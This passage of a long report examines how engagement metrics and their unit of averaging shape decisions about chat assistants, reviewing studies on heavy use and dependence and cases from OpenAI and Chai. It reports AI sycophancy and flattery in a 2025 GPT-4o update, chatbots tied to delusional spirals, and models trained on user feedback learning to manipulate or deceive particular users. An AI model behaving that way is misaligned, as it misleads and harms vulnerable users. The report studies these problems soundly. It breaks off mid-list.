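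The researchers also tried a mixed-effects model, a common choice for clustered data that allows each cluster its own rate. It estimated the average rate at 0.547, which matched neither the true average over observations (0.667) nor the average that counts each cluster once (about 0.49). An analyst using a more sophisticated model still has to choose a unit, and the model can make that choice harder to see.

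An equal-user average mostly avoids the problem, because each user contributes one number and the company assigned users independently. For a per-message average, Deng and colleagues point out that differences in cluster size add to the variance, and they recommend making clusters similar in size. A company that can choose its clusters can follow this advice, but an assistant's maker can't, because it doesn't control how much each person writes.

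Meta needed a margin of error for another kind of ratio, the percentage change between two groups' averages. Nie and colleagues used an older formula by the statistician Edgar Fieller, which allows the margin to be wider on one side of the estimate than the other. In Deng and colleagues' simulations, Fieller's intervals and the delta method's both contained the true value about 95% of the time once there were 200 users per group. But the simulated data had none of the extreme values found in message counts, so an experiment that includes a few very heavy users may need many more than 200 users per group.

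### What a cap gains and loses

Capping extreme users is a simpler way to reduce noise. In the example of 1,000 users, where 20 people send 2,000 messages each and the rest send 20, the standard error of messages per user is about 15% of the mean. If the company counts at most 100 messages from each person, the standard error falls to 1.6% of the mean. Without the cap, the company would need about 80 times as many users to get the same relative precision.

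A cap hides changes among the heaviest users. This matters little if the company wants to know about most users, but it matters a good deal if the company needs to forecast computing costs or find out whether the heaviest users are spending even more time with the assistant.

A cap on messages per person can also determine whether a per-message average rises or falls. In the same example, the per-message change in the reply rate is +5.7 points with no cap, +3.6 with a cap of 1,000 messages per person, and −1.8 with a cap of 100. The sign changes at a cap of 294. An analyst who picked the cap after seeing the data could get either result, so the company should set it before the test begins.

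### When the new version changes the weights

Random assignment makes the two groups alike only at the start of a test. In the earlier example, heavy users wrote more and light users wrote less. This gave heavy users more weight in the per-message average, which rose even though no user's rate had changed.

The average can also fall for the same reason. Suppose a new version splits long answers into steps, so that each of the 980 light users sends 30 messages instead of 20. The light users still answer 40% of replies within ten minutes. The heavy users still send 2,000 messages each and answer 60%. The heavy users' share of all messages falls from 67% to 58%, and the per-message rate drops from 53.4% to 51.5%. The company might conclude that the replies have become less engaging.

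An analyst can separate the two causes by splitting the change in the per-message average into two sums over users:

- the change in each user's rate × their old share of messages
- the change in each user's share of messages × their new rate

The first sum is zero here, and the second is −1.9 points. In a real test, nobody uses both versions at once, so the analyst has to compare groups of similar users instead of individuals. The analyst could instead weight people by how many messages they sent before the test, which the new version can't affect. New users have no such history, so the company would have to analyze them separately.

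Weighting users equally solves only part of the problem, because the new version can also change which users have a rate to average. Xie and colleagues describe a Snapchat test that changed how many notifications people received and should have had no effect on the app's speed. One performance metric had data for 67.79% of users in the group with the change and 68.24% in the other. That gap was enough to produce a significant difference in the user-level average (p = 0.03). Less active users and those with cheaper phones were more likely to have no data, so even a small change in who opened the app altered the mix of phones being measured.

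The researchers therefore suggest checking whether the same share of users has data in both groups. They looked at 61 tests that had changed how many days people used Snapchat. In more than a fifth of these, most of the performance metrics failed the check.

They offer two corrections, and both start by sorting users by phone model and earlier activity. One replaces a missing value with the value of a random user of the same type in the same group. The other reweights users so that both groups have the same mix of types. In the notification test, either correction removed the false effect. In another test, each reduced the false effect by less than 40%, and it remained significant.

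Both corrections assume that users without data would have had much the same results as users of the same type who have data. The corrections did very well in the researchers' simulations, which had this assumption built in. The assumption may be harder to defend for an assistant's reply rate. A person who stops writing because a new version annoys them probably differs from an equally active person who carries on.

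### Published tests of chat assistants

Comparisons like Snapchat's, with event-level and user-level results from the same tests, are hard to find for chat assistants. Without them, outsiders can't tell how often the choice of unit would have changed which version a company released.

In a related Meta paper, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of A/B tests on a chat assistant before running them. They trained a model on past sessions to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. They then had each new version reply to a fixed set of 4,832 examples, scored the replies with the model, and compared the average score with the current version's. They wanted this comparison to predict the difference in engagement after a seven-day test.

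On its own, the score predicted effects poorly. The researchers tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, and 68 of those comparisons had a significant effect. The score predicted an effect in 72 comparisons. It got the direction right in 24 and wrong in 31, and the other 17 showed no significant effect. All 31 wrong directions were among the 35 comparisons between models of different capability tiers. A formula that combined the score with other information, including which model was in the higher tier, got 58 directions right and none wrong.

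A measure of whether people return within hours can thus move in the opposite direction from a measure of engagement over a week. The unit of averaging may be part of the reason, but Li and colleagues at Meta note that the two measures also differ in time span, aggregation and population, so the reversal can't be attributed to the unit alone.

The fixed examples may also favor heavier users. Meta's researchers excluded conversations with only one user message, because their method needs several to choose from, and gave less weight to conversations with two or three. People who ask one question and leave therefore had no influence on the score, though the A/B tests may have included many of them.

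The accuracy of the predictions also depends on what the researchers average over. They measured it with F1, a score that combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that the formula predicted. The formula's F1 was 81.1% when pooled over all 113 comparisons, but 63.0% when each of the eight experiments counted equally. One experiment supplied 36 of the comparisons, while three supplied one each, and the formula scored zero on two of those three.

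## Whether heavy use signals benefit or dependence

A company that uses per-message averages or messages per user to decide what to release gives its heaviest users most of the influence over those decisions. That may do little harm if people use an assistant a lot because it helps them, but it is a serious problem if many of them find it hard to stop. Researchers have found evidence for both, partly because they have studied different products and people.

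### Evidence that active users are well served

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined logs from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, for April to September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one day up to 50 or more, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. About half of the sampled users were active on at least 26 days, a far higher proportion than among all Copilot users.

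To compare activity levels, the researchers averaged each conversation feature within each day a user was active, then across that user's days, then across the users in a group. Suppose someone has one conversation on Monday, which completes the task, and nine on Tuesday, three of which do. The daily rates are 100% and 33%, so the user's average is 67%, although only four of the ten conversations completed the task. This method gives each user in a group equal weight and keeps one busy day from dominating a user's average.

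More active users wrote more complex sentences, sent more messages per conversation, and did more programming and professional writing. They also appeared to complete more of their tasks. Compared with people active on ten days or fewer, those active on at least 26 days had a completion rate 19 points higher for summaries, 7.5 points higher for gathering information and 4.6 points higher for generating text. Finding websites was the only task for which their rate was lower.

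The completion label is unreliable, though. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each conversation had achieved the user's main task. When two people labelled a sample of the conversations, they agreed with each other on only 62% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25), and the model agreed with them on 52% and 39%. The sample overrepresented the rarer labels. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that the model would agree with the two people on 72% and 81% of conversations. Even those figures may not mean much, because if about four in five conversations are complete, a model that called every conversation complete would do about as well.

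Many of the conversations that the model classified as incomplete had no concrete task, such as one where the user wrote only "Hi". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete a task is. Someone who uses Copilot for company would score low on completion however much they enjoyed it. The measure suggests that active users bring more concrete tasks and perhaps get them done, but it can't show whether people who come for company are well served.

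The most active Copilot users already differed from other users in their early conversations. Over a typical user's time with Copilot, sentences became 6–10% more complex and completion rose by at most 2%, while the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large. So heavy users don't seem to have become skilled through practice. More likely, people kept coming back if they had suitable tasks or if their first attempts worked. Either way, frequent use is a sign that the product suits someone, but light users wouldn't necessarily get more done if Microsoft persuaded them to return more often.

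Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, the public log in which a few people asked for thousands of stories, and found much smaller differences between light and heavy users. One reason is that power users are over-represented throughout WildChat. Even its least active group devoted 14.5% of conversations to programming, compared with 5.1% for Copilot's least active group. WildChat's overall mix of uses was also closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its least active, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.26 rather than 0.34 (zero means two distributions are identical). The differences within WildChat may also be smaller because it identifies users by IP address.

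Companion-style users might benefit in ways unrelated to completing tasks. The closest evidence comes from a study of Ash, an assistant built for mental-health support. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. At the start and end, users rated their life satisfaction, relationships and sleep, and reported how many days they had left home in the past week. They also rated how often they and Ash worked toward shared goals, a standard question about the bond between a patient and a therapist. All five scores rose slightly.

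The researchers then tested whether each engagement metric predicted the final score once they had accounted for the starting score. The table gives the share of the remaining variation that each metric explained:

| Metric over four weeks | Life satisfaction | Relationships | Sleep | Days out of the home | Shared goals with Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | 1.05% | 1.15% | 1.11% | 0.64% | 2.15% |
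| Sessions | 0.97% | 1.00% | 0.88% | 0.76% | 1.91% |
| Minutes | 0.86% | 0.92% | 0.71% | 0.58% | 1.98% |
| Messages | 0.27% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.22% | 1.63% |

Active days, sessions and minutes significantly predicted all five outcomes, but message volume predicted only the sense of shared goals. Message volume was therefore more closely related to users' bond with the assistant than to the rest of their lives.

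The effects are tiny. Someone who used Ash on 27 days instead of 10 would be expected to score about 0.46 points higher on the ten-point life satisfaction scale. The contrast between messages and the other metrics is also less certain than it looks. More messages went with slightly better scores on every outcome, and the researchers fitted a separate model for each metric instead of testing whether the metrics differed. The average user had Ash open for 114 minutes a day and sent about one message every three minutes, so the minutes may include a lot of idle time, even though the researchers capped each session at two hours.

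The study had no comparison group, and people often start using a mental-health app when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved anyway. People who felt better may also have found it easier to keep up their sessions with Ash. The sample included only users who completed the in-app questionnaire after four weeks, and they were more engaged than Ash's users overall. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, and the other two disclosed payments or funding from it.

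### Evidence that heavy use goes with dependence

The trial run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal prompts, non-personal prompts or a free choice of topic).

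Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialization with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life. Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten equal groups by total time spent. In the groups that spent the most time, socialization fell significantly, while dependence and problematic use rose. Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time each day were lonelier at the end, after adjusting for their loneliness at the start.

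Usage time was still a poor predictor of how any one person's socialization changed. The correlation was −0.22, so usage time accounted for less than 5% of the variation. The trial may also have missed early changes in dependence and problematic use, because the researchers first measured these after a week of use.

The trial's heaviest users were not very heavy by other standards. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest averaged 27.7, while the heaviest child in the study of parental-monitoring data averaged 172.5. A trend between one and 28 minutes a day may not continue at three hours.

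As daily time increased, dependence rose more steeply among participants given non-personal prompts than among those who chose their own topics. Those prompts covered subjects such as budgeting and the history of technology, so a heavy user whose log looks entirely practical may still be dependent.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much heavier use. They collected logs from 19 people who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, counting both sides, an average of more than 20,000 per person. These people were in the study because of the harm they reported. Some answered a survey seeking volunteers on how chatbots might cause harm, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. Journalists who had investigated particular cases referred some participants. The researchers then dropped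 any log that showed no sign of delusion.

After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. The method can't show that romantic messages prolong conversations. Moore and colleagues predicted how many messages were still to come while holding constant how far through the conversation a message fell. If that position is a fraction of the whole, a message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 still to come, and one halfway through a 20-message conversation has ten, whatever either message contains. So the result mostly shows that romantic messages appear in long conversations. The researchers accept that such topics could either promote overuse or result from it.

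Long conversations also influenced this result the most, because the researchers counted each message as one observation. The median conversation had 14 messages, while the mean was about 82.

These logs also cannot show how common such harm is among heavy users, because the researchers did not collect logs from heavy users who came to no harm. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania gives a rough upper limit. Even if all those people were among the top 1% of users by volume, they would make up only 7% of that group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence are more common at high levels of use, but describes the evidence on mental health as limited, with small samples and almost no long-term studies.

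### Whether the extra use does the harm

The trial randomly assigned participants to versions and topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use could have made people withdraw from others, or people who were already withdrawing could have used ChatGPT more. Phang and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly longer (a correlation of −0.09). Something else could also have caused both. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have seen fewer friends and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for pre-trial scores would not remove that effect.

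Random assignment changed how long people talked, which gives some indirect evidence about whether extra use is harmful. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes averaged by those who used text. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice. If extra minutes did substantial harm by themselves, the engaging-voice group might have had worse outcomes. But the difference was less than two minutes a day, and the voice could have had benefits that offset any harm.

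When Fang and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT among people who spent equal time using them, both voice versions appeared to do better than text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. Random assignment protects this comparison less because the version affected how long people talked. Ten minutes a day is further above the average for text users than for voice users, so people who typed for that long may have differed from the start from people who spoke for that long. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made anyone better or worse off than not using it.

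Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomized how long people gave up AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for work and other practical tasks. About half agreed to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

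Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in this group also met others in person more often, with no detectable change in how long they worked. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an assistant. If this explains the result, a user can get good answers from ChatGPT and still miss out on conversations with other people. A measure of completed tasks would record the good answers but not the missed conversations, so the evidence from Copilot and from this experiment could both apply to the same person.

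The experiment also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the others. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, though an analysis that adjusted for dropouts gave similar results. About 19% of the 14-day participants who finished had used an assistant when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

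The experiment provides much less evidence about the heaviest users. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that its effect on loneliness depended on daily time, although the effect was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer. The estimate for daily time was almost zero (0.002, p = 0.965) but imprecise. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to +0.09. If the researchers measured daily time in standard deviations, the effect could nearly double or nearly disappear for someone whose daily time was one standard deviation above average.

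The experiment probably missed many of the people who depend most on AI, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. A programmer who needs ChatGPT to earn a living might refuse that offer, and so might someone who considers it their closest friend. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment also compared normal use with almost none, so it doesn't show what happens when a person goes from one hour a day to three.

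### Measures that could tell heavy users apart

Length alone doesn't distinguish a power user from a companion-style user, or a person who benefits from one who has become dependent. Heavy users differ even between general-purpose assistants. On Copilot, small talk made up 2.4% of conversations among the least active users and 1.5% among the most active. In the trial, among people free to choose their topics, casual conversation and small talk was the main category that grew with time spent. A metric driven by heavy users could therefore push one product toward better work tools and another toward more chat.

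Many people also belong to both groups. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought company or emotional support from AI in the past year. A single such conversation counted, so this doesn't show that companionship was their main use.

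An experiment by Kirk and colleagues shows how much can change while the amount of use stays roughly the same. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it act warmer and more eager for a relationship with some participants and colder with others. After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points.

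Attachment followed a different pattern. People who used the warm versions felt six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this gap widened slightly over the month. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health. The schedule largely fixed how long people talked, so counting minutes would have missed nearly all of this.

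A company could add several measures to its counts of messages and minutes:

- **Purpose:** the share of each user's conversations that involve affection, distress or role-play, and the share that involve practical tasks.
- **Results:** whether a user's tasks succeed, and how often the user has to repeat or correct a request.
- **Control:** whether users spend more time than they intended, and whether they feel restless or irritable without access.
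- **Life outside the product:** time with other people, sleep, and work or other obligations.
- **Liking and wanting:** how much users enjoy conversations, compared with how strongly they want to continue them.

The purpose of use comes closest to distinguishing a programmer from a companion-style user who sends the same number of messages. But it doesn't show which companion-style users are in trouble, and the trial's participants with non-personal prompts show that practical users can be dependent too. Whether users get the results they want matters most for power users, because their extra messages may be corrections. To measure this, a company would need a better label than Copilot's completion measure, and no such label would suit someone who uses an assistant for companionship.

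Loss of control is closer to the ordinary meaning of dependence than heavy use is. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks companion users to rate statements about spending "more time with my AI companion than initially intended" and becoming "restless or troubled" if they couldn't use it. The ratings could distinguish someone who talks for three hours as planned from someone who talks just as long after planning to talk for ten minutes.

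Questions modeled on addiction don't always reliably separate dependent users from others. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their own dependence on AI, answers to several standard questions showed no statistically significant difference between dependent participants and the rest. Both groups had a median answer of 1, the lowest possible, to a statement about finding it hard to control their use. Some correlations were moderate, up to 0.37, so the study may have been too small to detect real differences. The result also suggests that people who feel dependent don't necessarily recognize themselves in such questions.

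The most direct evidence of harm or benefit comes from users' lives outside the product, which chat logs don't capture and which may change slowly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensely people used chatbots separately from whether they used them for companionship. Sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots. The study corrected statistically for the almost two-thirds who didn't return, but people whose lives had changed most may have been the hardest to reach.

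Comparing how much users like an assistant with how much they want to use it is easier, because a company can ask for occasional ratings and compare them with each user's activity. Falling ratings from someone who uses the assistant more and more would be a warning sign of dependence. For a power user, they could also mean that an employer requires the tool, so the company would need to know what the person uses it for as well.

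Whichever measures a company picks, a simple random survey would reach too few heavy users. In the example of 1,000 users, only 20 are heavy users. If six of them reported losing control of their use, the estimate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 points. An overall average could hide such a small group, as OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab warn in their summary. Sampling a fixed number of people at each level of activity, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, would give the company enough heavy users to compare with one another.

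## Cases in which engagement figures shaped a model

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had decided to release it partly because people in an A/B test liked it. The company has since explained how it made that decision, but has not published the test's results or said how it averaged them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

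OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday, April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI traced the problem to training, where it scores the model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries,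 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and "usage patterns", which it did not define. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway, citing the positive signals from users.

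These measures probably had different units of averaging. A daily return rate normally counts each user at most once a day, so heavy users can't dominate it. If OpenAI calculated the rate that way, weighting users equally might not have changed the decision.

Ratings are different because one person can give hundreds of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the 20 heavy users would supply 67% of the ratings if everyone rated the same share of replies, and about half if heavy users rated half as large a share as the rest. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that even a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's responses. OpenAI hasn't said whether it limits how many of one person's ratings it uses in training or in a test.

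Without a breakdown by user, nobody outside the company can tell whether companion-style users, programmers or people in general favored HH. OpenAI's own explanation doesn't depend on heavy users. If most people prefer a slightly more agreeable answer when they see two side by side, the more agreeable model will score higher whatever the unit of averaging.

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than the version before it. The company's release process did not include a measure of sycophancy, which would have shown what OpenAI was giving up for those gains.

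Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. They describe some users who came back daily, for many hours a day, with devastating consequences. Each of those days would have counted as a success in a return rate. Fifty people among hundreds of millions are too few to noticeably change a product-wide average, whatever its unit, so OpenAI could only have found them by looking for signs of distress. At the time, its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation instead.

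After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned a trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and promised to improve its A/B tests. It didn't say whether it would change how those tests weight users.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

OpenAI had started to track usage closely only two years earlier, in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about whether a demonstration of AI impressed people than about how many used it.

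In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. The post also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

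OpenAI gives less importance to time spent, which reduces the influence of people who use ChatGPT for hours. But return rates don't show why someone came back. A person who opens ChatGPT every morning to plan the day counts the same in the daily figure as one who opens it every night because they can't sleep without it. OpenAI didn't explain how it measures whether people did what they came for, which is hard to judge from a transcript, as the completion labels for Bing Copilot show.

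In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Daily active users is a count of people, but its average over a month gives more weight to people who come more often. Someone active every day of a 30-day month counts thirty times as much as someone active once. In the earlier population of 100 frequent and 900 occasional users, 90 frequent and 45 occasional users appear on an average day. To raise that total by 5%, the frequent users would have to be active on nearly 97% of days, up from 90%. The occasional users could do it by going from 5% to 5.75%, which is less than one extra visit each every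 four months.

The arithmetic gives a company reason to pursue occasional or new users rather than keep its daily users online for longer, but it must also avoid losing daily users. In the example, losing one frequent user reduces daily activity as much as losing 18 occasional users. The memo's reported goal doesn't show which group OpenAI tried to win over, and the reporters don't give the result.

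OpenAI has since given users more control over ChatGPT's personality, including a choice of base styles such as "Friendly" and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A programmer and someone who uses ChatGPT for companionship can therefore get different tones from the same model, so the result of a single A/B test matters less for tone. The settings don't help with behavior that users can't adjust or don't notice, such as whether the model challenges a mistaken belief.

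### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After users protested, the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that the launch had revealed strong feelings even among people who showed no signs of AI-related delusions. OpenAI later wrote that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The protesters therefore seem to have included both people with practical reasons and people attached to the model, though OpenAI gave no numbers for either group.

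OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because the "vast majority of usage" had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This explanation combines two units, since "usage" presumably means messages or something similar, while the 0.1% is a share of people.

Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% of daily users could be about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. That may be too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people used the default model each day in 2025. At 300 million daily users, 0.1% would be 300,000 people.

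The 0.1% figure also depends on who could choose GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty subscribed (an invented figure) and the 0.1% is a share of all users, then 2% of subscribers were choosing GPT-4o on a given day. The 2% would still understate the model's appeal if many free users would also have chosen it.

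The share of messages could be larger or smaller than 0.1%. If a fraction u of users each send v times as many messages as everyone else, their share of all messages is uv / (uv + 1 − u). With u at 0.1%, and assuming that they write only to GPT-4o, the results are:

| Messages per GPT-4o user, as a multiple of other users' | GPT-4o's share of all messages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.8% |
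| 100 | 9.1% |

Even in the last row, more than 90% of messages would go to other models, so all four rows are consistent with OpenAI's statement about the "vast majority of usage". GPT-4o's share of messages could also be under 0.1% if people opened it only to draft a poem and used GPT-5.2 for the rest of the day. OpenAI hasn't published the number of messages, so we can't tell from this case whether GPT-4o's remaining users were heavy users.

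Some GPT-4o users were attached to the model. Fortune reported that users were "revolting" against the retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people but said that retirements let it focus on the models most people use. This time OpenAI kept to its plan, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the announced date. Less than a month later, the company retired GPT-5.1, which it had shaped partly in response to people who liked GPT-4o.

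Public complaints influenced OpenAI in opposite directions. In April 2025, its most vocal users hated the flattering update, and in August many people demanded a flattering model back. Complaints overrepresent people who post the most or feel most strongly, and those people may use ChatGPT all day or hardly at all.

### Chai's experiments with longer conversations

Chai Research set out to make conversations longer, and it published far more of its figures. In the 2023 experiments described earlier, Irvine and colleagues used a reward model to pick whichever of four draft replies the user was most likely to answer.

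Their training data contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A full conversation appeared once for every reply in it, so one with 500 replies supplied 100 times as many training examples as one with five. Nearly all the examples from the long conversation had a positive label, because only its final reply went unanswered. In the five-reply conversation, one example in five was negative. (The researchers later required two more user messages before they counted a reply as engaging.)

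So unless the researchers adjusted for length, which they don't mention doing, the reward model learned mostly from people in long conversations. If it only learned to recognize those people, this would have little effect on the choice of reply, because all four drafts continue the same conversation with the same user and their scores would all rise equally. But if companion-style users respond to different things than others do, the model would have learned more about which replies keep companion-style users talking.

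Conversations on Chai varied widely in length. On October 25, 2022, the platform had 531,044 conversations in which the user had replied at least once. Half had ten or fewer messages, counting both sides, but 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. On these rounded figures, the longest 530 or so conversations contained more messages than the shortest 265,000 combined. Users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day, so the longest conversations came either from subscribers or from people who returned to the same conversation for weeks.

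Irvine and colleagues found that the long tail of conversation lengths followed a power law, in which the number of conversations of length n is proportional to n raised to the power −1.8. Such a distribution has no finite mean, so the sample average keeps rising as more conversations are added. Real conversations can't be infinitely long, but a handful of very long ones would still determine the average. The researchers therefore redefined mean conversation length to include only conversations of at most 100 messages.

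That rule leaves out the longest conversations, while a cap would have counted each of them as 100 messages. Leaving them out can make an increase in engagement look like a decrease. Suppose that nine conversations have 10 messages each and a tenth has 90, for a mean of 18. If the tenth grows to 110 messages, the rule excludes it and the mean falls to 10. With a cap, the mean would have risen to 19.

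Chai's reported increase of up to 70% in this measure presumably reflects only short and medium conversations. People in the longest conversations had a large influence on the reward model, but those conversations did not affect the figure Chai used to evaluate it.

One experiment compared three reward models on new users over 30 days. The first predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would leave the reply alone instead of asking the chatbot to write it again, and the third whether both would happen. The table gives the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model:

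| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The retention figures each have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance could explain the gap between the second and third versions, but probably not the gap between the first and third. Chai usually screened versions by conversation length first, and under that procedure the second version might never have had a month-long test.

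Length is averaged over conversations and retention over users. The two metrics also differ in timing, since length depends on what people do today and retention on what they do in a month. Irvine and colleagues don't break the results down by how much people wrote, so the experiment can't show that heavy users preferred the first version. Their paper also reads like a draft, with "X%" in place of some results, and Chai had a commercial interest in good results.

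Chai then switched from measuring conversation length to measuring time spent. *Blending Is All You Need* records whether each user was active around a given moment and averages the results over everyone assigned to that version of the chatbot. Added up over a day, these averages give the average time per person, which heavy users can dominate. Unlike with Meta's depth metric, a version can't raise its score by driving away casual users, because people who leave for good still count in the average as zeros.

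Chai tested a system that picked one of three smaller models at random for each reply. The system had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Chai reports engagement time only as a ratio to a baseline model, without a breakdown, so a small group of users who stayed much longer could have produced that gain. The gain in retention must have come from more people returning.

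According to its own timeline, Chai Research was using direct preference optimization in all its production systems by August 2024. This training method changes the model itself, making it more likely to write the preferred reply. Chai claimed "a surge in daily active users and day 30 retention" after upgrading to larger models that October, but did not say how large the surge was. By January 2025 it was building systems to serve more than a million daily users.

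### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A model trained on users' reactions can also learn to behave differently with different people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps until its ratings stopped improving:

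1. The model replied to simulated users in invented situations, such as a smoker who asks a chatbot therapist whether it's too late to quit.
2. A second language model played each user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
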